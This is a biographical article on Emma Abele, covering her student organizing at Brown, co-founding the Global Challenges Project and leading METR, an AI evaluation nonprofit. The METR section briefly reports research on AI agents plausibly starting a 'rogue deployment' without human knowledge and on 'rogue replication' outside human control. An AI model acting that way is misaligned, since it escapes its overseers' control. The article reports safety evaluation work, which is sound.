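# Emma Abele: student organizer, co-founder of the Global Challenges Project and former executive director of METR

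## Organizing students at Brown University

Emma Abele started the effective altruism student group at Brown University and later helped found the Global Challenges Project (GCP), which supported student organizers elsewhere. She then became executive director of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and the risks that result.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Much of that work is cause prioritization, which means comparing problems to decide which most deserves extra money or work. The movement began with charity. GiveWell, a charity evaluator closely associated with it, looks for organizations that do the most good per dollar, mainly health programmes in poor countries. The movement later became concerned with farm animals and with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or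 of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The existential risks most often cited are engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

Many people in the movement come to focus on existential risk through longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. A student discussion leader in The Williams Record's *How best to do good?* explained the reasoning by comparing a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. The second war kills only one percent more of humanity, but the student thought it far worse because it also prevents any future people from living. Someone who gives no weight to future people would consider the two wars almost equally bad.

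Student groups teach effective altruism through an introductory fellowship, a course of weekly readings and discussions. At Brown Effective Altruism, the summer 2021 course ran for nine weeks. The first week was purely social. In the other weeks, fellows spent a couple of hours on articles, videos and thought experiments, then met in groups of four or five with a facilitator for 80 minutes. The organizers asked fellows to treat the ideas as something they might act on, rather than as good conversation. Those who finished could take a more advanced fellowship that focused more on careers, join group projects or apply to help run the group.

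### From fluid mechanics to student organizing

Abele came to organizing from engineering. METR describes her earlier background as fluid mechanics and education about large-scale societal challenges. Daniel Harris, who runs a fluid mechanics laboratory at Brown, lists an Emma Abele in his *Curriculum Vitae* among the undergraduates whose theses he supervised, from October 2018 to December 2020. Brown University's *People* page for the laboratory lists her among its alumni, with a senior thesis in 2020. It is safe to infer from the name, university and subject that this is the same Emma Abele.

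Her name is also on a paper from that work, *Passive Control of Silane Diffusion for Gradient Application of Surface Properties* (2021). It describes a way to coat a glass slide unevenly with silane, a silicon compound that changes how liquid sits on a surface. Howard, Bernardi and colleagues taped a small 3D-printed chamber, open at one end, over the slide and let silane vapour drift in. Molecules stuck to the glass as they went, so the coating was dense near the opening and thin at the closed end. A simulation of randomly wandering particles, each with some chance of sticking at every step, reproduced the main trends. The technique could help in building chips that imitate the uneven surfaces of living tissue. The paper lists a Brown alumni address for Abele, which suggests that she had graduated by November 2021.

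In her short profile on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, Abele lists starting the Brown group, working on EA Virtual Programs, doing some research on cultivated meat (meat grown from animal cells) and volunteering at ALLFED. EA Virtual Programs runs online fellowships, which are open to people with no group nearby. ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, studies how to feed people if a nuclear winter or a similar catastrophe ruins ordinary farming. No public source gives her degree, the date she started the Brown group or her role at Virtual Programs.

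Abele may have done her cultivated meat research in Harris's laboratory. From 2020, Harris held grants from the Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat, to model bioreactors, the vessels in which cells grow. But Harris does not connect Abele with those grants.

Brown already had a student group for effective giving when Abele began. In *Pledge one percent to One for the World*, Flynn (2018) urged students in the campus newspaper to join a chapter whose members pledge a small share of their money to charities backed by strong evidence. Abele thought general EA groups should encourage their members to start specialized groups like this one, and she mentioned on the forum that she was getting some Brown EA students to start one on alternative proteins. Brown now has an Alternative Protein Project, with Harris as its faculty adviser since 2024, but it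 is unknown whether the project grew out of Abele's effort.

### Projects for students who had finished the course

Abele and several other organizers planned a programme for students who had completed an introductory fellowship but had few ways to act on its ideas. Each student would choose a project, alone or in a group, and spend about five hours a week on it for a few months. This would let students test whether a given career suited them with much less commitment than taking a job.

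The organizers asked forum readers to suggest projects, and Abele set three criteria. Undergraduates had to be able to finish the project in the time allowed. The project had to build career capital (skills, credentials and contacts useful later) or test the student's fit with a common EA career path. It also had to carry little risk of accidental harm.

One reader asked whether she had considered steering students into internships and volunteer roles instead. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people found new charities, took interns for as little as five hours a week. Abele replied that the organizers had thought of this and had made it part of their "funnel", but that there was still room for projects, though she did not say why. An intern has the advantage of a supervisor and of somebody who wants the result. The best argument for projects is probably that few organizations will let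 a second-year student try forecasting or policy research, while students can start projects in those fields on their own.

Another reader recommended writing cost-effectiveness estimates, as they had done while looking for work. The reader said the estimates had probably done nothing to improve the world but had been a huge help in applying to GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, though neither made an offer. Abele agreed and added the idea to her list. It fit a programme in which the student's training mattered more than the finished product.

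In spring 2021 Brown Effective Altruism ran a programme along these lines called SHIPs (Student-led High Impact Projects), with students from Harvard, Brown, Stanford, Yale, MIT, Waterloo, Rice, Rutgers, NYU and AUS. Applicants had to have completed an introductory fellowship and be interested in applying EA ideas to their career plans. The first stage, which took about a month, helped them work out which project would benefit them most. Those who already had a good idea or had been through a career mentoring programme could skip it. The group's suggested projects, most of which involved some research, included literature reviews, impact evaluations, surveys and interviews, forecasting, workshops and reading groups.

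The public description of SHIPs does not mention Abele, but it is very likely the programme she had announced. The entry requirement, purpose and campus are the same, and the spread of universities fits her mention of fellow organizers.

There is almost no evidence of how SHIPs went, and no public figures show how many students finished a project or changed their plans because of one. One participant posted three of their ideas on the forum: lobbying to make the altruistic option the default (in organ donation, for instance), persuading celebrities to donate effectively, and studying a switch of US farm subsidies from conventional meat to alternative proteins. The participant admitted they lacked the background to do these projects well and hoped others would take them up. A reader pointed out that entirely different parts of government would handle the various default policies. These are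 large projects for five hours a week, and they suggest that choosing one of the right size was the hard part, though one student's list cannot represent a whole cohort.

After GCP had created its own career programme, one organizer commented on *What comes after the intro fellowship?* that student groups still needed to develop everything between the introductory fellowship and graduation.

### What to tell progressive students first

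Abele's clearest statement about recruiting students is a single sentence she posted on 6 June 2021, in a discussion about why left-leaning Americans so often dislike effective altruism.

The discussion began with *What Makes Outreach to Progressives Hard* (O'Keefe 2021). Cullen O'Keefe had led the EA group at Harvard Law School and had largely failed to get progressive law students to promise even modest sums to GiveWell's charities. The students mostly objected to aid. They argued that international charity has a paternalistic history, and that rich donors seem to repeat it when they choose for poor recipients. They also said that charities speaking for the global poor often have no leaders from the poorest countries, and that ranking interventions by cost-effectiveness looks like a way of avoiding systemic change.

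Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, noticed that most of these complaints were about "GiveWell style EA" and guessed that an introduction based on longtermism might do better. He suggested starting with climate change and then pointing out that future generations lack political representation on every other issue too. Two readers of *What Makes Outreach to Progressives Hard* had doubts. Stefan Schubert thought some progressives would see the very long run as a "luxury problem" and concern about it as a sign of privilege, especially when it involved AI. Another commenter, JoshYou, expected many of them to associate AI risk with Elon Musk and Silicon Valley and judge it on that basis.

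Abele had tried the idea, which Todd had called speculative. Based on conversations with many Brown students, most of them very progressive, she reported that "longtermist-first and careers-first EA outreach does better", apparently because GiveWell-style charity attracts objections.

This is some evidence for a general rule, but it is weak. Abele gave no numbers and did not say whether "better" meant interest, sign-ups or students who stayed. She also combined career advice with longtermism, and the two could work for separate reasons. Students don't need an opinion on foreign aid to want career advice, so the advice alone could account for the whole effect. Brown also already had One for the World, so students who liked the idea of giving had another group to join, and Abele may have been talking to those who were less receptive to it.

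The same thread shows the risk of generalizing from one organizer's experience. O'Keefe believed that One for the World did better among undergraduates than at Harvard Law School because of views that students form in college. Another commenter then reported that someone new had started raising pledges at the law school and had secured about $20,000 a year in roughly two weeks. O'Keefe conceded that the trouble may have been "more local to my approach".

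Other organizers would present the same ideas in different language. *Spaces and Bodies*, by someone who had spent two years introducing college students to EA, recommends borrowing leftist rhetoric. O'Keefe had given the example of a Yale member who described a giving pledge as a use of "class privilege". One reader replied that a line like that on a local group's website would have made them less interested, because it signalled a political ideology.

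The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports university groups worldwide, has a different objection to leading with any one cause. It argues for "principles-first" groups, which teach habits of thought such as impartiality, caring in proportion to the number affected, and facing trade-offs. These groups leave the choice of cause to the student, whereas a group that opens with longtermism influences that choice from the start. CEA reasons that students are at a valuable stage of their careers for honest exploration, and that they explore better among people who disagree with them.

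The two positions can both be true. Abele was reporting which opening held students' attention, and CEA is describing what a group is for. They conflict if the opening determines who stays, which it probably does to some extent. CEA has not shown that its kind of group gets better results. Its targets for a pilot at ten leading universities other than Brown include putting 50 students a year through the introductory fellowship and having at least eight a year take significant action. It has no cause-first groups for comparison. Brown now has both kinds of group. The university lists an EA club whose topics range from global health to existential risks, and its *UCS Recognized Undergrad Student Groups* includes BAIST, a separate group for students worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

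### Whether longtermism decides the ranking

About a year later, Abele argued that longtermism matters less than people in effective altruism (EA) think. She was responding to *EA is more than longtermism*, posted on 3 May 2022, which disputed the complaint that EA now cared only about longtermism. The post cited Open Philanthropy's grants, in which global health still received the most money and AI risk was a closer second than before. Critics in the comments looked instead at what the movement taught. One counted five sections on causes in the standard introductory fellowship, three of them on longtermism, and found no critique of longtermism in the course.

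Abele objected to sorting people into causes by whether they were longtermists. She wrote that people imagine a flowchart in which longtermists work on AI safety and everyone else ("neartermists") chooses between global health and factory farming. Her own views had not followed that pattern, since she had once ranked factory farming first for longtermist reasons and at another time ranked biological risk first for neartermist ones. By the time she wrote, she ranked AI risk first regardless of her views on longtermism. She believed that most people in EA, including herself, overrated philosophical questions and underrated empirical ones, such as AI timelines (how soon very powerful AI will arrive), how much effort it would take to make bioweapons obsolete, or which diseases cause the most intense suffering.

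Invented round numbers can illustrate when she is right. Suppose a billion dollars given to the best health charities saves 200,000 lives. With eight billion people alive, spending the same money on AI risk saves as many of them, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 40,000. A donor who cares only about people now living should choose AI if the reduction is larger than that, and health if it is smaller. A longtermist who expects a thousand future people for every person alive today would still choose AI down to a reduction of about one in 40 million. Longtermism therefore changes the choice only if the reduction is between those two figures.

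The answer to *Does longtermism vs neartermism boil down to cases of tiny probabilities* is nearly yes, but the probability that matters is the reduction in risk that money can buy, which may be tiny even when the danger is large. The two views can therefore also disagree about a likely catastrophe that nobody knows how to prevent. Timelines matter too, as Abele said they would. Most people now alive are exposed to a danger ten years away, but few are exposed to one eighty years away, so the neartermist case for preventing the later danger is correspondingly weaker.

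Longtermism also affects which catastrophes someone would prioritize preventing. A neartermist has little reason to prefer preventing a disaster that kills everyone over an equally likely one that kills 99 percent of people, but for a longtermist that may be the most important distinction. It applies to ALLFED's subject, food after a disaster, because food could determine whether the survivors recover. In another forum comment, Abele asked to hear more about the argument that making a post-disaster civilization safer could compete with making the present one safer.

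So her claim holds for AI if the risk is near and money can reduce it appreciably, and it weakens as either condition fails. The philosopher David Thorstad offers her some support. In *The Scope of Longtermism*, which came up in the same discussion, he argues that decisions in which long-run effects far outweigh everything else may be rarer than longtermists suppose. *Longtermist causes is a tricky classification* uses invented characters to show the practical problems the labels cause. Pluto accepts the longtermist argument, so nobody tells Pluto about openings in animal welfare. Ariel works on AI safety, so everyone assumes she is a committed longtermist.

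If Abele's second view is right and the case for working on AI does not need longtermism, it is harder to defend her first view, that organizers should open with it. Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, applied this idea to recruitment. Longterm Wiki's *EA and Longtermism* summarizes her post as arguing that outreach should talk about AI and biological threats directly, because many people who care about existential risk find the EA and longtermist labels off-putting. Zabel acknowledged that in 2022 few people working full-time on existential risk had been recruited purely that way. At a campus like Brown, such a pitch would also face JoshYou's objection about Silicon Valley, without an opening discussion of climate change to soften it.

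## Co-founding the Global Challenges Project

GCP began in spring 2021 as a four-person team. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects meant to strengthen the movement, gave the team $84,000 for a year's work. According to the fund's *May 2021* (2021), Abele and James Aung were to work full-time, and Bella Forristal and Henry Sleight half-time. The grant therefore provided at most $28,000 for the equivalent of each full-time post.

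Aung had run the EA group at Oxford. Buck Shlegeris, who assessed the application for the fund, wrote that people generally seemed to consider the Oxford and Brown groups among the most successful of their kind. He also noted that Abele had run an intercollegiate projects programme, which was almost certainly SHIPs. The grant was mostly a bet on Abele and Aung, whom Shlegeris called "energetic and entrepreneurial" and trusted to choose good projects as they went.

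The team was first called the Student Career Team. *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022) gives its new name, the Global Challenges Project (GCP), and lists Abele, Aung and Sleight as its leaders. The fund's reports do not identify founders, but those three led the organization under both names, and Forristal was there at the start. In her forum profile, Abele called GCP a "new meta EA org", meaning one that supports the effective altruism movement itself instead of working on one of its causes.

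### A summer in Oxford

The team's first large project was a summer programme for student organizers in 2021, which Abele and Aung ran. The fund added $55,200 for travel and stipends so that about ten organizers could live together in Oxford. A few came from groups that were not yet well established, and Shlegeris thought those groups would have a noticeably better chance if their organizers spent the summer with people who had already built strong groups.

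The programme went about $10,000 over budget, bringing the cost to about $6,500 per organizer, excluding Abele's and Aung's salaries. The fund also paid $25,000 for Jake McKinnon to live with the group. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) explained in *May-August 2021* that McKinnon had a strong record of helping organizers understand effective altruism's ideas more deeply.

The team also planned to give student groups resources that each would otherwise have to make for itself. Forristal would travel and give introductory talks, while the team would write workshop material and hold events for organizers. CEA was working on similar support at the time, but Shlegeris wanted several teams to try because so much depended on doing it well.

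By the end of 2021, GCP was advising groups and managing some student groups itself. It had also taken on EA Books Direct, which sent out free books about effective altruism. The fund gave the team another $105,318 in the middle of the year to expand and to cover the Oxford overrun. Towards the end of the year it gave a further $174,000, partly for the salaries and expenses of the groups that GCP managed.

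Shlegeris had said in advance that the fund would judge a renewal by whether people who ran student groups found the team particularly helpful, and by the quality of what the team produced. After the summer, Shlegeris wrote that there was "solid evidence" that the Oxford programme had produced a lot of value, but did not publish the evidence. The renewals alone are weak evidence, because the fund accepted 71 percent of the applications it considered in the first of those two rounds and 78.5 percent in the second.

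### Why train organizers

A student group can introduce dozens of people a year to effective altruism, so a better organizer affects all of them. If ten organizers in an Oxford house each met CEA's target of 50 students a year in the introductory fellowship, they could shape the first impressions of 500 students. Recruiting 500 students directly would take far more than two people.

This only matters if student groups change what people do, and the best evidence on that comes from an Open Philanthropy survey of people working on the projects it valued most. Bergal and Zabel, two Open Philanthropy grantmakers, described the results in 2022, when they launched funding for student organizers. Respondents gave EA groups 6 to 7 percent of the credit they gave to all EA-related sources for being on their current path. Two thirds to three quarters of that share went to student groups, or about 4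 or 5 percent of the total. The average is low, but a fairly large fraction of respondents gave a great deal of credit to a group they had belonged to at university.

Zabel also noticed that some universities' groups had done much better than others, even among top universities, and inferred that moderate differences between organizers matter a lot. For example, Zabel was "pretty confident" that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth the money if it made the group five percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of average. For someone who organizes for 300 hours a year, the raise costs $4,500, which implies that one more very strong group is worth at least $90,000 to the funder. By that standard, the Oxford summer was worth its $6,500 per organizer if it made each group about seven percentage points more likely to be very strong.

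That standard is low, and GCP may well have met it. But the inference from the differences between universities is shaky, because universities also differ in their students and in how many of them would have found effective altruism without a group. If those differences explain most of the gap, training organizers achieves less than Zabel's example suggests.

Asya Bergal warned that training organizers can easily do harm by giving them bad advice or wasting their time, and wanted new projects to prove themselves on a small scale. Bergal worried most about ambitious organizers with a weak understanding of their subject, because they can misrepresent it to many people and put off the most promising ones. Asked to choose, Bergal said it was better for organizers to become more truth-seeking than more ambitious, partly because there had already been a big push towards ambition.

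A summer spent only on recruiting tactics would have made that problem worse, but McKinnon's presence in Oxford suggests that the ideas got some attention too. Bergal and Zabel evidently thought well enough of GCP to name it as one of the organizations they would refer student groups to for hands-on help that Open Philanthropy did not offer.

### From organizers to student workshops

Bergal also listed useful projects that nobody had clearly taken on, including events where promising group members could meet professionals. GCP's three-day workshops for students later filled that gap.

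GCP held, or at least planned, one of its early workshops in Berkeley over the Thanksgiving break. According to *Global Challenges Project—Existential Risk Workshop*, it was free, with help for travel, and covered the arguments about existential risk from AI and biotechnology. The year was probably 2022, because applications closed on 23 October and GCP usually set its deadlines for Sundays. That date fell on a Sunday in 2022 but not in 2021, 2023, 2024 or 2025.

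If that date is right, the workshops probably began while Abele was still at GCP. Like the approach she had found to work at Brown, they opened with existential risk and careers and left out GiveWell-style charity. But there is no direct evidence that she designed them.

Abele began working with METR's founder in March 2023. The date she left GCP is not public, so the two jobs may have overlapped. Also in March 2023, Open Philanthropy made its first known grant to GCP, $687,589 for several community-building projects, including a summer programme for group leaders and a mentorship scheme that paired newer community members with more experienced ones. The period the grant covered is unknown, and Abele may have had little to do with the work it paid for.

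The grant was larger than the $468,518 the EA Infrastructure Fund had given the team directly. That total includes a final $50,000 grant in July 2022, which appears in Longterm Wiki's *Support for the Global Challenges Project*. A change of funder was to be expected, because the fund had adopted a policy of not supporting organizations that already had Open Philanthropy's money and planned to ask for more, although it allowed exceptions.

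Open Philanthropy's later grants to GCP were only for student workshops. It gave $441,000 in March 2024 for workshops on reducing risks from AI and biotechnology and another $496,000 that November, bringing its total to about $1.6 million. The Oxford team had set out to help the people who taught students, but within a year of Abele joining METR's founder, GCP's main funder was paying it to teach students directly.

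### How a workshop worked

The Global Challenges Project (GCP) advertised its 2025 workshops to students aged 18 or over who had shown some interest in AI safety or biosecurity, even if they were unsure how much either mattered. It also welcomed students who had read introductory material and did not know what to do next, and students who were already planning a career in one of the fields. The application took 15 to 30 minutes. GCP chose applicants who seemed likely to benefit most at their current stage, so it told them not to treat a rejection as a reason to stop.

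Admitted students received introductory reading beforehand so that people from different backgrounds could follow the same sessions. Over a long weekend they heard overviews of both fields, discussed the arguments and met professionals. They also got career advice and a list of things to read or apply for. GCP wanted them to work out what they thought about the risks and which careers to explore.

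In *Apply for Global Challenges Project’s fall workshop in Boston by Sep 8*, Wyatt Smith describes attending an earlier workshop with three other students from Williams College, probably in January 2024. Four experts presented their research and then stayed for hours to talk. Smith spent the weekend talking with students from around the world and praised the vegan food. The workshop was Smith's first contact with effective altruism outside Williams. Smith was recruiting for the next workshop and hoped that enough Williams students would go to fill a carpool, so the account is not impartial, but it shows how the student groups that GCP once advised could supply its workshops with participants.

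GCP planned six workshops for 2025, three in Oxford, two in Boston and one in Berkeley. A workshop typically had 20 to 35 attendees, according to *AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop*, so six would have had about 120 to 210 in total. Each student paid $35, which covered meals and a bed for the weekend. Even 210 tickets would have raised only $7,350, so grants must have paid for nearly everything. The fee may have been mainly meant to discourage no-shows.

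It is unclear how many of the six workshops took place. GCP changed at least part of the schedule. It had planned Oxford workshops with deadlines in February, June and November, but later advertised one there with a deadline of 1 August. *October Workshop* shows that GCP also moved the deadline for the October workshop in Boston back by a week, to 7 September. The original plan gave no exact date for Berkeley.

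### Did the workshops change anyone's plans?

GCP has not published a participant survey or figures on what its students did later. Even good figures would be hard to interpret, because many participants might have entered AI safety or biosecurity anyway. They had already shown interest in those fields when they applied, and GCP picked the applicants it thought would benefit most. To estimate its effect, GCP could have compared what narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected applicants did later.

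GCP told students that the weekend workshop would help them decide where they stood. By that standard, the workshop succeeds even if a student finds the arguments weak and goes into medicine, but a funder that wants more people working on catastrophic risks would count that outcome as a failure. If GCP judged itself by how many students went on to work on those risks, it had a reason to persuade them as well as inform them.

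A residential weekend is a persuasive setting, whatever the organizers intend. Most of the speakers had chosen to work on the risks they described, and GCP promised students the company of "like-minded" peers. CEA argues for principles-first groups on the grounds that students explore better among people who disagree with them, and that argument applies fairly strongly here. Three days is also a short time to judge a disputed forecast about AI, especially for someone who first encountered the subject in the pre-reading.

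In GCP's defence, it told applicants plainly what the workshops were about, and it admitted people who doubted that the risks were a high priority. Students didn't have to commit to anything at the end, and they had months or years of university left in which to change their minds. Those who lost interest would have spent a weekend and $35. The objection would be stronger against a programme that asked students to leave university or take a job on the spot.

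### The handover to Kairos

GCP's leaders later left for other jobs, and the nonprofit Kairos took over the workshops, probably in late 2025. Topaz announced the change on the EA Forum for Kairos and presented it as a way to keep GCP running. Kairos already ran SPAR, a remote programme in which people do research under a mentor, and Pathfinder, which supports student groups. Topaz expected participants in one programme to go on to others, and the workshops to give Kairos an entry point for generalists and people without technical skills.

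Kairos was by then becoming the main source of help for AI safety student groups. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) closed its funding for university groups on 22 July 2025. Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* directs AI safety groups to Pathfinder and EA groups to CEA. The closure does not explain the handover, since organizations with full-time staff that run programmes for students can still apply for grants.

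Topaz said that GCP cost about the same per participant as SPAR, although only GCP had to house and feed them. Topaz also said Kairos believed GCP's effect on participants was "within an order of magnitude" of SPAR's.

The claim about cost is plausible, because a weekend is short and mentoring takes a lot of staff time. The claim about impact is very loose. If SPAR does 100 units of good per participant, GCP could do anything from 10 to 1,000. At equal cost, a funder should expand SPAR before paying for another GCP workshop if the true figure is 10, and do the reverse if it is 1,000. Topaz probably meant that GCP was somewhat less effective but still comparable, since someone who thought it was better would have had good reason to say so.

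Kairos said it had seen data showing that the workshops had a strong record of motivating talented people to enter these fields, but it did not publish the data or explain how it measured impact. It made this claim while announcing that it had adopted the programme and was hiring someone to run it. But Kairos would have had little reason to take on raising money and finding staff for the workshops if it thought they were useless. Its decision is therefore reasonable evidence that they did some good, though not of how much.

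The workshops stopped during the transition, so GCP may not have held the last of those planned for 2025. Kairos thought the next one would probably be in March or April 2026, but it is unclear whether it went ahead. Kairos wanted a director who knew enough about AI safety and biosecurity to present them and answer sharp students' questions. The director would also lead OASIS, Kairos's workshops for student organizers, and so would do both the work that Abele and Aung had started with in Oxford and the work that GCP had since moved to.

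## Helping to build and lead METR

In March 2023 Abele became chief of staff of ARC Evals, a project that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. Beth Barnes had started it inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit led by the researcher Paul Christiano. That December the project became an independent nonprofit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Abele became its executive director in April 2024 and went on leave in February 2025. Her background was in fluid mechanics and student organizing rather than AI research, and METR credits her mainly with managing people and helping to set strategy.

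### Why an outside body tests AI models

METR studies AI agents, models that can carry out a series of actions on a computer with little help. It wants to find out whether the companies developing the most advanced agents are on track to lose control of them. METR argues that once the danger was obvious, events could move too quickly for anyone to respond, so people need early warnings backed by evidence and a way to verify what developers are doing about the risk.

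Developers test their own models too, and know them better than any outsider. But a worrying result can delay a product, which gives a company a reason to stop testing early or play down what it finds. METR's *Updates* lists several reviews of companies' own risk reports. The one from November 2026 covers what the AI company Anthropic wrote about the risks of automating AI research.

The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) compares AI with aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals, which once had little oversight and now have independent evaluations. The comparison is a good argument for outside testing, but METR has much less power than the regulators in those industries. While an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft, METR can only publish its findings, and it needs a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

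METR is most independent of AI companies in its funding. It takes no money from them and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But it accepts a lot of free access to their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could withdraw that access, and METR would then have to pay for it or do less work.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI nevertheless gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to private information about how they used them, for its first Frontier Risk Report, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes. METR needed more than public models to reach its conclusion that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge.

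### The time horizon

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), after timing people with relevant expertise on two existing sets of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones. Each model attempted each task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and the researchers fitted a curve that gives the model's chance of success at any task length. Such a curve can be written as p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the horizon, and b determines how fast the model's chances fall as tasks get longer. As an illustration, if b were 1, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that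 take a skilled person 15 minutes.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best public models had a horizon of about an hour. The hour is how long a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner. The tasks are largely in software and have checkable answers, so the figure is a poor guide to work where people disagree about what a good result is. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Measuring also becomes more expensive as horizons grow, because it means paying skilled people for days of work on a single task.

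### From research project to independent nonprofit

ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC. It took the name METR on 4 December and described its time at ARC as an incubation period.

An incubated project can use its host's legal identity, board, payroll and bank account, so researchers can start work without setting up their own. A project that leaves has to create these itself. In the United States, it normally incorporates, appoints directors who are legally responsible for it, and applies for charitable status so that donors can deduct their gifts. It then has to move its staff, money and contracts. An evaluator must also agree terms with AI companies for handling confidential information, since an agreement with the old host may not cover the new organization.

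The project also needed millions of dollars in funding for the 18 months from July 2023, according to Giving What We Can's *ARC Evals*. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, recommended a $220,000 grant from its public fund. Longview liked how direct the plan was, which was to test whether a model can do something extremely dangerous and, if it can, demand strong guarantees that it won't.

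ARC Evals developed the same idea into responsible scaling policies, which it described publicly a week after announcing the separation. Under such a policy, a developer decides in advance which safeguards it will need once its models reach a given level of ability. By February 2025, METR had listed safety policies from at least eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR says its early work provided the idea behind many of them. The companies wrote the policies themselves, and METR cannot enforce them.

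METR's *Emma Abele* says she "helped form METR as an independent non-profit" but doesn't list what she did. The administrative work of a separation would usually fall to a chief of staff rather than a research lead like Barnes, so Abele probably did much of it.

### Sharing the leadership with Barnes

By April 2024 Abele was METR's president. On 26 April METR announced that she would become executive director and Barnes head of research. PulseAugur's *METR names Emma Abele as new Executive Director* reproduces the opening of the announcement. METR said it had been adjusting its leadership as it grew, to fit the team's needs and the strengths of its key members, and was now formalizing the new structure.

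According to a machine-written summary on PulseAugur, a news aggregator, Abele had effectively been co-executive director with Barnes. This is plausible because METR was formalizing a structure rather than bringing in a new leader, but such a summary is weak evidence for the exact arrangement.

According to an earlier METR profile, Abele took on more responsibility over time, especially for growing and managing the team, and worked closely with Barnes on key decisions and strategy. Barnes had the technical background. She had worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting progress in deep learning and, at OpenAI, had tested models before their release, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. They therefore seem to have set strategy together, with Abele responsible for the organization and Barnes for the research.

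As its team grew, METR advertised in spring 2024 for someone to recruit and lead engineers who would build tests of whether a model is dangerous, and thought a former founder might suit the post. By September it was also looking for a head of operations, who would initially manage one or two full-time staff and some contractors, and by October it was advertising for a head of people. Organizations usually create posts like the last two when their existing managers can no longer handle all the hiring and administration.

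METR's *Head of Operations* also mentions a chief executive, a chief operating officer and a head of research. Barnes was head of research, so the chief executive was presumably Abele under a different title. If so, she had a senior manager under her to run daily operations and could spend more time on hiring and strategy.

### METR's work while Abele was executive director

In May 2024 METR began hiring engineers for a project to test whether AI agents can do AI research. Agents with that ability could help build their own successors, and AI might then advance faster than the work of making it safe. By the end of the year METR had compared agents with human experts on a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench. METR did this work while Abele was executive director and later used the tasks in the time horizon study, which produced its best-known measurement and was published in March 2025,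 a month after she went on leave.

METR's *Sitemap* for 2024 also lists evaluations of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, and a piece on "rogue replication", the danger that AI agents could copy themselves and spread outside human control. That October, Barnes (2024) wrote in *METR Updates & Research Directions* that METR wanted tests on which a higher score means a more dangerous model, and a given score indicates how dangerous the model is and when it needs safeguards. The time horizon partly meets the first aim, because an agent that can complete longer tasks can usually do more harm. It falls short of the second, because a company can't determine which safeguards to adopt from a model's time horizon alone.

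METR had less access to unreleased models at this time than many people assumed. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, which LessWrong released as a podcast episode in May 2024, METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. *Head of People*, a METR job advert from later in 2024, credits METR with making it an industry norm to test models for autonomous abilities such as self-replication. Both accounts can be right, because a company can adopt the tests and run them itself, which leaves the public relying on the company's own account of the results.

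METR also advised US agencies on three drafts:

- In June 2024 it commented on guidance about generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards.
- In September it asked the US AI Safety Institute to expand its advice on safeguards and on capability elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model may fail a test only because it lacks the right prompt or software tools, and a tester who stops there will mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one.
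- In October it responded to a rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which would make companies report on advanced models and computing clusters. METR made suggestions about security and red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses.

METR submitted these comments as an organization, so they are evidence of its positions and not of Abele's personal views.

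METR's first large-scale funding came the same month. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the nonprofit TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the policy research organization RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million, roughly 77 times the grant Longview had recommended the year before. METR would develop tests of whether AI systems can act autonomously, and would help companies and governments run them. RAND would focus on misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological attacks. Its president, Jason Matheny, welcomed the project in RAND's *Canary* as the first in which RAND would assess frontier AI systems still in development.

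An executive director is normally responsible for raising money on this scale, so Abele probably played a substantial part in it. METR thanked the funders in its announcement but did not credit any staff member.

Canary's goal was that by 2027 any new AI system could be rigorously evaluated for safety before its release. In January 2025, three months after announcing the grant, METR argued that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage the risk. A company can use a powerful model internally long before selling it, and a thief could steal it during that time, so a test just before launch comes too late to prevent harm from either. Canary's tests would still be useful, but developers would have to run them earlier and more often. METR did this kind of earlier evaluation for its 2026 report on the models inside four companies.

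### METR and Abele since February 2025

Barnes now leads METR as chief executive. Chris Painter is president, the title Abele held before April 2024. In September 2026, Painter gave the US Senate written testimony on AI agent incidents. Stephanie Palla, the director of operations, oversees finance, staffing and business operations, according to METR. METR lists seven people in operations and at least 25 technical staff.

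METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months, more than four times its share of the Audacious money. Donors may pay these over several years, so the total does not show METR's annual budget. METR plans to spend the money on projects that include studying what agents can do on their own, tracking whether AI systems are starting to improve themselves, assessing risks and investigating incidents. Its supporters now include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to provide technical help to the European AI Office.

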